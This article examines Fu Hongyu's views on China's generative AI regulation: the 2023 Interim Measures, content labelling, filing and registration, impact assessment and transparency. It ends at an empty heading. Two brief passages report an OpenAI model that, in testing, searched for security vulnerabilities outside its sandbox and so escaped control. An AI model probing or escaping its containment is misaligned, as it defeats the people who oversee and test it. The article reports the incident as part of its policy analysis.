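# Fu Hongyu on China's generative AI rules and the 2023 Interim Measures

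## Fu Hongyu and the rules under discussion

Fu Hongyu directs the AI Governance Center at Alibaba Research Institute, the policy research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Fu works on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence, and China's AI rules bind Fu's employer. The central rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), or "Interim Measures". The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's lead regulator of online services, issued them with six other government bodies. Since 15 August 2023, they have applied to chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public in mainland China. Three other sets of rules in the same system cover recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and labels on AI-made content.

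### Posts and publications

A 2025 biography from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) lists Fu as director of the institute's AI Governance Center and Data Economy Center, and as head researcher of Alibaba's Science and Technology Ethics Committee. Fu still held these posts in July 2026. Fu is also an adjunct associate professor of public administration at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance, and leads major projects of the National Social Science Fund, a state research programme.

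Alibaba created the ethics committee to write an ethical framework for its AI work, with accountability mechanisms for algorithms and privacy. According to *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an article on the company's news site, Alizila, seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy were to sit on it with Alibaba's researchers and compliance staff. Cheng Li, the chief technology officer who was to head the committee, said on Alibaba Cloud's site that it aimed to become "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". Both accounts come from Alibaba and date from the launch, so they are evidence of what the company intended, but not of whether the committee has stopped any product.

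The biography credits Fu with three reports: *Generative AI Development and Governance*, *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* and *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. Its list of journal articles is longer:

- *Building a People-oriented AI Governance System*
- *Three Basic Issues of AI Impact Assessment*
- *Coping with Uncertainty Challenges*
- *Realising AI Transparency*
- *Generative AI Governance Model and Risk Analysis*
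- *Clear and Transparent Data Technology*

Fu also co-wrote an expert draft of a Chinese artificial intelligence law, a proposal with no legal force. The list gives no co-authors for the articles, although *Coping with Uncertainty Challenges* has two, so a title's presence on the list is weak evidence that Fu wrote the work alone.

### Alibaba's stake in the rules

The rules apply to Alibaba in several roles because it builds generative models, sells access to them through its cloud business, and runs platforms that must check labels on AI-made content.

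Alibaba's best-known model family began with Tongyi Qianwen, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). When Alibaba unveiled it, the company planned to build the model into its own businesses and let customers and developers use it to make their own AI features, according to Futurum Group's *Alibaba Cloud Raises Generative AI Stakes with Tongyi Qianwen Launch*. Alibaba Cloud, which sells the model, is China's largest cloud computing business and leads the group's development and sale of AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba's AI development could be stop-and-go*.

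The Interim Measures place duties on the "provider", which Article 22 defines to include anyone who offers a generative AI service through a programming interface, the connection by which a customer's software calls a model on someone else's servers. A cloud company that sells this access can therefore be a provider even if the person typing the question has never heard of it. Under Article 2, the Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use the technology without offering a generative service to the public in mainland China.

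Alibaba also runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, where merchants upload product pictures, many of them now made with AI. The 2025 labelling rules impose duties on both the company whose tool makes a picture and the site that shows it, and Alibaba can be both.

A proposal from Fu to lighten providers' duties would also save money for Fu's employer, Alibaba. That doesn't make Fu wrong, but such a proposal needs support from outside Alibaba.

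### What is on record

The earliest dated item is a journal article from January 2023. *Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty* (Jia, Zhao and Fu, 2023), which the biography lists as *Coping with Uncertainty Challenges*, sets out a theory of agile governance, meaning regulation by rules and standards that officials revise quickly as technology and industry practice change. One of its three case studies covers the risks of deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Jia Kai is the first author. The article appeared half a year before the Interim Measures, so it cannot be a comment on them.

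Two later documents carry Alibaba's name and are easy to mistake for Fu's views. Juan Deng of Alibaba presented the company's approach in February 2024 in *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance*. Deng (2024) divided the life of a generative service into model training, service launch, content generation and content dissemination, and matched risks and controls to each stage. *Global AI Governance and China's Approach*, an undated draft report from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba Group, describes government, industry and scholars in China as having reached a basic consensus on governing generative AI after more than a year of exploration. Fu's job makes it plausible that Fu contributed to such documents, but that is not enough to attribute their statements to Fu.

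On 24 April 2026 the institute posted an article under Fu's name alone, Fu (2026), *The Institutional Position, Mechanisms and Reform Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of whom an algorithm may affect and how, used to choose safeguards. The title closely resembles that of the impact assessment article mentioned in the 2025 biography, and the two may be the same article. If so, the April date is only when the institute circulated it.

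Fu's most recent remarks come from a press interview in Chengdu on 25 July 2026, during a week of digital-economy events held under APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum. Cai Ding reported the interview for the *National Business Daily* in *Open-Source Ecosystems and Agile Governance Will Reshape the AI Industry* (2026). The article gives Fu's description of China's regulatory approach as a whole, mostly in Cai's paraphrase. A second report of Fu's remarks, Red Star News's *Chengdu Can Form a Full-Life-Cycle Digital Industry Ecosystem* (2026), quotes Fu directly and at more length on price competition between AI companies, open-source models for small firms and Chengdu's prospects, but contains nothing about regulation.

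No comments by Fu on the April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures, the final text or content labelling have been found in Chinese newspapers or the institute's publications. On deep synthesis, there is only the joint article. The two works on generative AI listed in the biography may well discuss the Interim Measures, but their titles don't show what Fu argued.

### Four sets of rules, 2022 to 2025

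The algorithm recommendation rules took effect in March 2022. They cover services that use algorithms to select, rank or push content, such as a news feed or a page of suggested products. Their most important requirement for generative AI is algorithm filing, under which companies whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise society must submit details of their algorithms to the CAC. The rules also affect what feeds show. Liang Zheng, a deputy head of Tsinghua's AI governance institute, told Wang Meihua in *When Technology Challenges Ethics, How Can Governance Keep Up?* (2026) that platforms may not cater entirely to a user's preferences and must mix in some random items.

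The Deep Synthesis Provisions followed in January 2023. The main duty relevant here is labelling. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where synthetic content could confuse or mislead the public, and Article 16 is the basis for marks inside the file. The provisions also regulate what a service may produce. Zhong Lun (2024), a Chinese law firm, applied them and China's older rules on online content to services like ChatGPT, and concluded that a chatbot company is both a content producer and a content platform. In its view, the company must keep unlawful material out of its answers and also take on a platform's duties to manage accounts, review what circulates and respond to emergencies.

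The Interim Measures settled the first half of that analysis for generative AI. The main duty is in Article 9, which gives the provider the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so the company is responsible if its model generates something unlawful. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to Zhong Lun's *Key Points of the Draft Measures for Generative AI Services* (2023). A CAC meeting approved the final text on 23 May, and it was published in July. Kawashima (2025), in *The Balance between Regulation and Innovation in China's Generative AI Regulation*, calls the change between the two versions an abrupt turn towards innovation. Article 17 adds a security assessment and the algorithm filing of 2022 for services able to sway public opinion. Article 12 requires providers to follow the Deep Synthesis Provisions on labels.

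The form of those labels remained fairly open until March 2025, when the CAC and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* (2025), or "Labelling Measures". These took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard containing the technical details. The Labelling Measures mainly require providers to add an explicit label, which users can plainly perceive, to content that could mislead, and an implicit label, which users normally cannot perceive, to the file's data. The CAC's stated purpose was to let people establish which content is AI-made, who made it and where it came from. Inside Privacy (2025), a law blog, noted that the CAC had already named labelling among the targets of its 2025 campaign against online misinformation.

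### Labelling one product picture

Suppose a merchant uses an AI tool to generate a picture of a kettle on a kitchen counter from a text description, then posts it on a shopping site. The kitchen does not exist, and the kettle on sale may differ slightly from the one in the picture.

The provider of the image generator is the first to label the picture. A shopper could mistake the picture for a photograph, so it counts as content that might mislead, and Article 4 of the Labelling Measures requires a conspicuous mark at a suitable place in the image, typically a short text in the corner. If the merchant can download the picture, the downloaded file must also contain the mark, so a notice on the generator's web page is not enough.

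The provider must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information at the head of a file that software reads and people rarely see. The label has to contain:

- an indication that the content is AI-generated or synthetic;
- the name or code of the provider;
- a number identifying this piece of content.

The Labelling Measures encourage but do not require a digital watermark, a signal embedded in the image itself. The CAC explained in its published answers to journalists that watermarking multimedia files is still technically difficult or may raise companies' costs. The drawback is that metadata, though easy to write, is also easy to lose, since a screenshot of an image is a new file without the old header.

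Article 9 allows a provider to give a merchant, on request, an advertising picture without the visible "AI-generated" mark, provided that the user agreement makes the merchant responsible for labelling and the provider keeps logs, including who received the picture, for at least six months. The exception covers only the visible mark, so the metadata stays. To inform the public, the merchant must declare the picture as AI-made when posting it and use the site's labelling function.

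The Labelling Measures cover services that disseminate online content. They do not name shopping sites, but a site where merchants publish pictures to the public fits that description on an ordinary reading. Article 6 then requires the site to check the metadata and act on what it finds.

| What the site finds | Notice it must place beside the picture |
|---|---|
| Metadata clearly marks the picture as AI-generated | The picture is AI-generated |
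| No implicit label, but the merchant declares AI use | The picture may be AI-generated |
| No implicit label and no declaration, but the site detects a visible mark or other traces of AI | The picture is suspected of being AI-generated |

In each of these cases the site also adds metadata containing its name or code and a content number, so that the file records where it has been posted. If the site finds no metadata, declaration or trace of AI generation, the kettle image is posted as an ordinary photograph. How often that happens depends on how accurate the site's detection is, and the Labelling Measures set no minimum accuracy.

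Cases where the evidence conflicts are harder. If the merchant says the picture is a photograph but the metadata marks it as generated, the site goes by the metadata, because the first case in Article 6 depends only on that. If the metadata is gone but the words "AI-generated" are still legible in the corner, and the merchant declares nothing, the site's notice need only call the picture suspected AI content, which is weaker than the label already on it.

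The metadata can also be wrong. Article 10 forbids anyone to forge, alter, hide or maliciously delete a label, or to use improper labelling to harm others, and Article 13 leaves the penalties to existing laws. But the Labelling Measures give merchants no procedure for disputing a notice on a genuine photograph, so the site would have to create one.

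## Agile governance: what Fu approves of in China's approach

Fu praises how China makes AI rules more than any particular rule. In the July 2026 interview in Chengdu, Fu called the country's approach "agile governance" and described how it works without naming a regulation. The Interim Measures are a good test of that description because the CAC published both a draft and a final text, and comparing them shows what regulators changed after hearing from industry. Fu spoke three years after those changes, and there is no evidence that Fu had a part in them.

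### The July 2026 interview

According to Cai, Fu said that Chinese regulation covers both AI models and the services through which people use them. Regulators set clear red lines for companies. Strong standards bodies then quickly adopt the industry's best practices, which helps the rules keep up with the technology. Fu described this as a mix of top-down and bottom-up methods, apparently meaning that the state sets the limits and companies supply much of the detail.

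In discussing how to balance innovation and safety, Fu compared governance to fastening a seat belt in a speeding car. Fu wanted safety built into AI systems at every stage, from data through training to deployment, with public feedback to make the technology more responsible, but did not call for slower development.

Fu took a similar view of cooperation in the Asia-Pacific. Fu thought the region's economies should first build basic capabilities where these are missing, then use common procedures to coordinate safety standards and infrastructure. Fu saw no need for a single regulator or rulebook imposed from above.

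Cai's report contains no example of a red line or of a company practice that became a standard, so the praise is too general to confirm or refute without checking the rules.

### The theory behind the phrase

In the January 2023 article that Fu wrote with Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, "agile governance" has a more exact meaning: a "third way" between self-regulation by companies and conventional supervision by the state. They argue that neither of those copes well with algorithms in general use, and they identify three difficulties: collective ignorance, unclear objectives and dependence on relationships. Their remedies are collective learning, peer review and repeated revision in response to feedback. Besides deep synthesis, they study the fairness of algorithms that assess the risk of crime and who is responsible for what recommendation algorithms show.

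Learning from industry and frequent revision both reappear in Fu's 2026 remarks. Clear red lines are harder to fit into the theory, because regulators can't easily set limits in advance if neither they nor companies know what a new technology will do. Regulators could set fixed limits on matters the state has already decided, such as banned political content, and leave the rest to standards that can change. The Interim Measures largely resemble this approach.

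### What changed between April and July 2023

Han Kun Law Offices, a Chinese law firm, published a comparison of the draft and the final text on 14 July 2023. The table gives the main changes to companies' duties, with translated quotations.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Article 7: providers must be able to "guarantee" its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Article 7: providers must "take effective measures" to raise its quality and strengthen the same four properties |
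| Accuracy of output | Article 4: generated content "shall be true and accurate" | Article 4: providers must take "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Banned output | Article 15: besides filtering it, providers must prevent a repeat "within three months", for example by retraining the model | Article 14: providers must promptly stop and remove it, correct the problem by retraining or other means, and report it |
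| Over-reliance on the service | Article 10: providers must guard against it for all users | Article 10: providers must guard against it for minors |
| Profiling | Article 11: providers may not profile users from what they type and how they use the service | No equivalent ban |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Article 6: required for every service offered to the public | Article 17: required for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society |
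| Penalties where no other law sets one | Article 20: a warning and an order to correct; in serious cases, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Article 21: a warning and an order to correct; in serious cases, suspension |

The scope also changed. The draft covered anyone who would "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. The final Article 2 drops "develop" and adds the exemption for organisations that offer no such service to the public. The draft already mentioned the public, so part of this change is clarification. It was still useful, because the draft left it unclear whether a system licensed to one company for internal use counted as a public service, as Sun and Zeng point out in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

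This change fits Fu's description well, since the final text regulates the service and does not cover research. It fits less well with Fu's call for safety from data to deployment, because the duties in Articles 7 and 8 concerning training data and the people who label it apply only to providers. Elsewhere in the interview, Fu discussed an OpenAI model that, during testing, searched on its own for security vulnerabilities outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A Chinese laboratory whose unreleased model did the same would have no duties under the Interim Measures if it offered nothing to the public.

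The softer duties on data and accuracy also fit Fu's account, because they bring the law closer to what companies can do. Developers take much of their training data from the internet, and Sun and Zeng consider it practically impossible to guarantee that such material is true and objective. The final text replaced the draft's duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. This made the rules more workable but the red line less clear. A company knows what "guarantee" means, even if it cannot comply, but "effective measures" could mean almost anything until a standard or an official decision defines it.

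Sun and Zeng also say that the duty to prevent banned output from recurring was removed. This overstates the change, because Article 14 still lists retraining among the ways to correct the problem. The Interim Measures dropped the three-month deadline and added a duty for providers to report unlawful content to the authorities.

The final list of banned content is no softer than the draft's. Article 4 drops a vague phrase about content that might disrupt the economic or social order and refers instead to what laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Kawashima treats this as a clarification, which would support Fu's point about clear lines. But the same sentence adds a ban on content that harms "the national image", and it is hard to see how an engineer would turn that into a test for a chatbot.

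Fu's description of agile governance does not explain the lighter penalties, since a regulator can respond quickly to new technology and still keep strong penalties. The loss of the power to terminate a service matters more than the loss of the fine. The deleted fine was small for a large technology company and applied only where other laws set no penalty, so regulators can still impose fines under the Cybersecurity Law and the data laws.

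The final text dropped the ban on profiling users and, for adults, the protection against over-reliance. But it expanded two duties from Article 13 of the draft, which required providers to handle users' complaints and to deal promptly with requests to correct, delete or block personal information. Article 15 now also requires providers to set up a convenient channel for complaints, publish how they handle them and how long a reply takes, and report the outcome. Article 11 adds requests to see, copy or supplement personal information. These duties are the closest the Interim Measures come to the public feedback that Fu wants, although complaining about one answer gives users much less influence than having a say in how a company designs its model.

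### How quickly the rules and standards moved

The record supports Fu's point about the regulators' speed. The CAC and its partner agencies adopted the Deep Synthesis Provisions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, and Kawashima thinks the new chatbots had already made them outdated. The CAC published its draft for generative AI about five months later. Kawashima doesn't think the draft was rushed, because it shows wide research into how companies train and improve such models. The CAC approved a revised text only thirteen days after comments closed.

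Between May and July 2023, according to Sun and Zeng, the national committee for information security standards published two lists totalling 48 planned standards, three of them specifically about generative AI. Ten days after the Interim Measures took effect, the committee issued a voluntary guide to labelling AI-generated content. A draft mandatory standard came in September 2024, and the final version took effect a year later. Companies therefore had guidance almost at once and about two years to work with it before a national standard became binding, which is much the process Fu describes.

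It is harder to show that the standards bodies absorbed *best* practice. Sun and Zeng believe that several changes to the Interim Measures came from the comments of companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and of research institutes attached to government ministries. They do not name Alibaba, though their list is not meant to be complete. This is reasonable evidence that industry influenced the text. But a company that asks the regulator to remove a three-month deadline is explaining how burdensome compliance would be, which may be useful to know but isn't a safety practice that others should copy.

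### Zhang's objection

In the 2024 draft paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, is much more critical of the same changes. She argues that the Interim Measures and similar local laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". She thinks their main effect is to assure companies, investors and officials that the state wants the AI industry to grow.

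Zhang's argument depends on how Chinese officials read the law. Agencies and courts answer to the political leadership, so they look to new legislation for signs of what the leadership wants, and a change between drafts can be as informative as the final wording. In her example, an early draft of the E-Commerce Law had eight detailed data protection provisions, most of which disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them. Industry and investors took the lenient result as a sign of official support. If regulators and judges read the Interim Measures the same way, they will treat AI companies leniently even where the text would let them be strict.

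Zhang also gives reasons why the state would want this. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. In 2023 it was also trying to restore business confidence in a weak economy, while American export controls were cutting Chinese companies off from advanced chips.

Control of content remains strict, and Zhang regards the security assessment before launch as a licensing requirement that no other country had. But she expects lenient enforcement on other harms. Much of the text repeats existing law without settling what it means. For example, providers must respect intellectual property when they train models, but the Interim Measures don't define what would infringe it. Zhang thinks lenient enforcement may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but she worries that regulation will then lag behind the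 technology until an accident, or even a disaster, exposes the gap.

Comparing the two texts supports much of this. The profiling ban, the protection of adults against over-reliance and the power to terminate a service all served the public in some way, and the final text dropped all three. Sun and Zeng also see the changes as favourable to business, though their view is not fully independent, since Zeng was Zhang's research assistant on the paper. However, the final text expanded the duties on complaints and personal information, which counts against the word "little". Lenient enforcement was a prediction in 2024, and only the record of later cases can confirm it.

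Fu did not address Zhang's argument in the interview, but Fu's position contains a partial answer. Under agile governance, the first version of a rule is not meant to be complete. Labelling is the best example. The Interim Measures mentioned it only briefly in 2023, but by 2025 it had become a detailed set of duties, which help the public directly by showing which content a machine made. Someone who judged Chinese regulation by the July 2023 text alone would miss this. Zhang herself notes that the "interim" status of such rules weakens their promise to industry, since the government can tighten them later.

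After the OpenAI incident, Fu argued that attackers and defenders in cybersecurity face unequal risks, and that governance should concentrate on strengthening defence, including by using AI to protect infrastructure. Fu thought Chinese open-source models showed promise for this. Better defences would reduce the harm from a model that escapes control, but they would not help regulators learn what companies are testing, so they would only partly address Zhang's worry about regulatory lag.

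Fu's account is weakest on protections that cost companies money. Standards that draw on industry practice will tend to include what companies already do or are willing to do. They are unlikely to restore a ban on profiling users, because companies have good commercial reasons to profile them. Public feedback might correct for this, but in Cai's report Fu does not explain who would collect it or whether companies would have to act on it. Because Fu works for a company that the rules bind, the argument would be stronger with an example of a standard that regulators adopted despite industry resistance.

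### The Tsinghua and Alibaba paper

*Global AI Governance and China's Approach*, a joint paper from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, defends agile governance more bluntly than Fu does. It names Gu Dengchen and Liu Ming of Alibaba and two people from Tsinghua as authors, but not Fu. It mentions a United Nations resolution of July 2024, so it dates from that month or later, though well before Fu's interview.

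Tsinghua and Alibaba ask governments to be patient and warn against regulation that runs too far ahead of the technology and depresses the industry's expectations. They reason that excitement about AI produces exaggerated claims, which lead regulators to treat possible risks as if they had already arrived. They think existing tools are fairly mature for older kinds of AI, but recommend an agile and flexible framework for newer kinds, whose risks people do not yet understand well. They also claim that only the people who develop and apply the technology can perceive its risks directly, though people harmed by a system may notice some of those risks sooner. Their claim would give companies a privileged place in writing the rules.

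Alibaba was already using much of Fu's vocabulary. The joint paper quotes a white paper from the previous year in which the company called for agile governance by many parties and a framework covering the whole life cycle of a system. Fu's 2026 description therefore closely follows the company's established position, though the quotation doesn't show who wrote the phrases first.

The joint paper ends by claiming that a failure to develop is "the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk". Zhang quotes almost the same sentence from the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan, writing in July 2023, to illustrate the views of those who wanted a lighter text. Tsinghua and Alibaba also recommend safeguards, including risk management frameworks and international channels for reporting dangers. Still, their advice to hold back on regulation until the risks are better understood goes further than anything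 in Fu's reported remarks. It also fits poorly with Fu's own comparison to a seat belt, which has to be fastened before a crash to be useful.

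## Filing, assessment and disclosure: what Fu criticises and would change

Fu's criticisms are much harder to document than Fu's praise. Fu did not complain about filing in Cai's report, and readers can't tell from the titles of Fu's articles on algorithmic impact assessment and AI transparency which duties Fu would cut, keep or add. Any reform would have to start from Article 17 of the Interim Measures, which brings together several procedures that companies often confuse.

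### Who has to do what under Article 17

Article 17 applies to a service that is open to the public in mainland China and able to shape public opinion or mobilise society. The Interim Measures define neither "the public" nor that ability. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment for Generative AI Services* (2023), Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, lawyers at Han Kun, write that a product sold only to businesses may still reach the public if those businesses use it to answer their own customers. Even a test version may count once it has enough users, in their view.

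Xie and Zhao use a 2018 regulation on security assessments to interpret the condition on public opinion. The regulation lists forums, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and similar services, as well as any other channel through which the public can express opinions. They advise companies to read this broadly, because an audience of unspecified users or a comment function may be enough to meet the condition.

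A service that meets both conditions needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The provider carries out the assessment itself and is responsible for the result. In August 2023 the CAC, the police and the industry ministry each had their own assessment rules, and it was unclear whether the government would merge them. For the algorithm filing, the provider must submit its details within ten working days of starting the service, and regulators then have thirty working days to deal with them. Xie and Zhao found that the process usually took two to three months in practice, because officials often asked for more documents.

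Article 17 does not mention service filing. The CAC runs it under the Interim Measures as a separate procedure covering the generative service as a whole, and applications that directly call a filed model register instead. The written rules let a company file its algorithm after launch, whereas *Has Your Company's AI Been Filed?* (2026), by Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda, treats service filing and registration as steps to complete before launch.

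| Procedure | What the company has to document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Its organisation and staff, data security, account management and content review | The police, the CAC or the industry ministry, depending on the rules that apply |
| Algorithm filing | The company, the algorithm and the product, with a report on the algorithm's safety | The CAC, through an online system |
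| Service filing | The model's origin, training data, capabilities, safety measures and content controls | The local cyberspace office, then the CAC |
| Registration | Who runs the application, which filed model it calls, what it offers and how it is kept safe | The local cyberspace office |

### A chatbot, a shop and an internal tool

Suppose a company trains its own language model and offers it as a chatbot to anyone in mainland China who opens an account. On a broad reading, the chatbot meets both conditions in Article 17 because its audience is open. The company therefore has to carry out a security assessment, file its algorithm and complete service filing. According to Zhu and Lü, it would usually have to complete service filing even if it ran an unfiled open-source model on its own servers instead of training one.

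A shop that sells kettles faces a shorter process if it adds a website assistant that answers shoppers' questions by calling a filed model through an API. The shop has to register with the local cyberspace office because it is offering a generative service under its own name. Many companies mistakenly believe that the model developer's filing covers them. Zhu and Lü describe an unnamed company that relied on the developer's filing until local inspectors told it to correct the problem.

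It is less certain whether the shop also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Under Xie and Zhao's broad reading, it may need both because any shopper can use the assistant, even though an assistant that discusses only kettles seems unlikely to mobilise society.

The shop can write instructions for the model, or let it look up answers in the product manuals, and still need only registration. But if the shop fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the shop's own data), the result may count as a new model that needs service filing. Zhu and Lü found no published threshold for this. They suggest checking whether the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) have changed, whether its abilities have changed materially, and whether the company now controls the model independently.

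This gap weakens Fu's description of the red lines as clear, and it affects the companies Fu most wants to help. Fu told Cai and other reporters that developers can use open-source communities such as ModelScope and Hugging Face to make derivative models cheaply for narrow uses, which gives start-ups a chance to break the large companies' technical monopoly. A start-up that did this and opened its model to the public would probably face service filing, while a competitor that only called Alibaba's filed model would need registration. The firm trying to depend less on large companies would then face the heavier procedure. Fu did not mention this problem in the interview.

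A published threshold for fine-tuning would let a start-up know its duties before it paid for training. Someone wary of lighter duties could argue for a low threshold, because fine-tuning can weaken the original developer's safeguards. Regulators would then learn little about the altered model from the original filing.

The third company runs a question-answering tool that only its employees can use. Because the tool isn't offered to the public, the Interim Measures do not apply, and the company needs neither service filing nor registration. It still has duties under China's data and privacy laws if employees paste in customers' records, contracts or job applications. If the company later opens the tool to its customers, it will be in the same position as the shop, or as the chatbot company if it built its own model.

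### What a filing number proves

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed service filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). In September and October, the CAC added 133 services, three of which run on phones, and local offices registered 224 applications.

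Zhu and Lü report that the totals six months earlier were 868 and 530. Registrations grew by about 80 per cent in that time and service filings by about 43 per cent. One likely reason is a national campaign against abuses of AI applications, which began in April 2026 and made missing filings and registrations an early target. Officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products in its first stage, but that number covers many kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing. Some of the growth in registrations may also reflect more businesses adding AI to their products.

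Filing also matters to a company's business partners. In July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a large app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, telling developers that they lacked the necessary licences. Xie and Zhao expected customers in closely regulated industries, such as finance and medicine, to start demanding proof of filing from suppliers.

The police give that proof less weight. On 6 December 2026 the cyber security bureau of the Ministry of Public Security described filing as "an entry procedure, not proof of safety", in a statement carried by the business news outlet Yicai (2026) under the title *Generative AI Security Needs Our Joint Protection*. The bureau added that a developer's filing does not exempt companies that call its model, which must register and carry out their own security assessment if they serve the public. This removes much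 of the doubt about whether the kettle shop needs an assessment, at least in the police's view.

The bureau's other complaint was that companies buy security equipment they never use and adopt policies they never carry out. It warned that if a company cannot show during an inspection that it has followed a policy, that policy may become evidence of poor management. The documents a provider submits for filing could therefore be used against it later, since they describe the staff and controls it is supposed to have.

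A company could cite the bureau's statement to argue for less paperwork, because a long procedure is hard to justify if it doesn't prove safety. But the bureau asks for more: intent checks on high-risk requests, routine security inspections, and logs showing where data came from and what the company used it for.

### Impact assessment

HKU's biography gives Fu's article on the subject the subtitle *Policies, Mechanism and Reform*. The title that Alibaba Research Institute used in April 2026 also mentions reform. Neither title indicates whether the article favours stricter assessments, lighter ones or a different procedure.

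In *Clarifying the Logic of Algorithm Safety (Impact) Assessment*, Jia Kai (2024), Fu's co-author on the agile governance article, distinguishes assessment from ordinary regulation. Ordinary regulation targets harmful results, while an assessment examines how a company builds and uses an algorithm, without first having to prove what caused a particular harm. Jia thinks this suits algorithms because their risks depend on the setting, their workings are hard to explain, and their harms often appear as probabilities across many cases. He argues that an assessment should leave a record others can learn from and lead the company to change its design in time.

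Jia compares three models of assessment. Environmental impact assessment sets stricter requirements for projects with larger effects, involves the public and compares alternatives, but it is slow, and full publication could expose trade secrets. The data protection assessments required by European law rely on cooperation between companies and regulators and let companies decide whether to publish, which risks letting companies capture their regulator. Canada uses a questionnaire of more than 80 questions to place automated systems that make administrative decisions in one of four risk levels. Jia doubts whether a fixed list can cover every risk and whether officials can learn much from set answers.

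China's version was still new when Jia wrote. In February 2024 the national cyber security standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*, a non-binding technical document that covers training data, models and safety measures. The assessor marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. Jia likens this to Canada's questionnaire and defends using a preset list, because companies left entirely to themselves may produce uninformative assessments. But he does not want officials to apply the list rigidly. He also leaves some practical questions open, including what should happen when a service fails an item, how the assessment should connect with algorithm filing, and how to judge the quality of a self-assessment.

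Under Jia's approach, the chatbot company would keep recording risks and corrections in its assessment after launch, instead of completing a one-off checklist. If regulators also linked the assessment to algorithm filing, the company might be able to use the same evidence for both, which would save work without necessarily weakening the check.

The main objection concerns who does the assessing. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, points out that such a system depends on knowledge that only an algorithm's creators have, so it needs their good faith, which commercial incentives can undermine. A chatbot company that finds a serious flaw a week before launch has a reason to understate it. Jia sees a similar danger in the European model, but he gives companies and outside assessors the main role because they have the information and resources. His position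 would be stronger if he answered his own question about judging self-assessments.

Wang Yuxiao, Wu Shaoqing and Zhang Jingyi, researchers at a state institute for information technology, propose a narrower use of assessments in *Practical Solutions of Algorithm Impact Assessment System* (2024). They think current practice covers too many kinds of algorithm and that its methods are not transparent enough. They would sort algorithms by initial risk, then concentrate on complex machine-learning systems and how people use them. An assessor would examine the input data, the results, the means of intervening and how the company responds to people who exercise their rights.

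Under this proposal the kettle assistant might need only a brief review, while the same model giving medical advice would get a thorough one. Alibaba already sorts its own applications in a similar way. *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, says a report by Alibaba and a state standards institute describes a matrix that sets risk levels by industry, ethical sensitivity, technical features and audience. The proposal's weak point is the initial sorting. If the company supplies the facts for it, an understated description could let a risky service avoid the thorough review that would have exposed the risk.

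### Transparency

The title of Fu's article *Realising AI Transparency: Methods and Content* doesn't indicate whether "transparency" means disclosure to users, to regulators or to outside researchers.

Users of generative AI services currently learn fairly little about them. According to the CAC, an application already on the market should show, prominently or on its product page, which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and its filing or registration number. A shopper can therefore identify the model behind a shopping assistant, but can't learn from these details why it recommended a particular product.

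China's Personal Information Protection Law goes further for automated decisions. Article 24 requires them to be transparent and lets people demand an explanation when a decision greatly affects their rights. An Jincheng (2023), in *On the Levels of Algorithmic Transparency*, finds this too general to settle the important questions. He values transparency because it helps improve algorithms and prove facts about them, and because it limits the power of those who run them and respects the people they affect. He distinguishes models that people can understand directly from explanations that a company produces afterwards. He also distinguishes information about the model from information meant for its users. He proposes a layered system of flexible, intermediate and strict rules instead of a single general duty.

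Under such a system, the kettle shop would know more clearly what it had to explain and to whom. But a strict rule could also place a new burden on the shop by requiring an explanation that it could get only from the model's developer.

Shen Weiwei, a law professor, would rely much less on disclosure. In *The Myth of the Principle of Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), Shen argues that transparency is often neither feasible nor necessary, and that holding companies accountable afterwards works better than regulating them in advance. Disclosure would still play a supporting role. Under this approach, providers would have to explain less before launch but would face more serious consequences if their services caused harm.

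Shen's argument is persuasive for technical details that no user could interpret, but weaker where people do not know that an algorithm has affected them, because they are unlikely to complain or sue. Holding anyone accountable afterwards also requires evidence, which is one reason the police bureau is interested in logs. If Fu's article favours lighter disclosure, Fu would need to explain how that evidence would be preserved.

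Alibaba's safety report shows how much a company can disclose without harming itself. It describes how Alibaba simulates attacks on its own models and keeps a store of approved answers to common questions. Because disclosure was voluntary, Alibaba could also choose what to leave out. Concordia AI called the report a rare case of transparency from a major Chinese developer, but noted that the practices mostly serve compliance with Chinese rules and that the report does not discuss catastrophic risks.

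### The expert draft of an AI law

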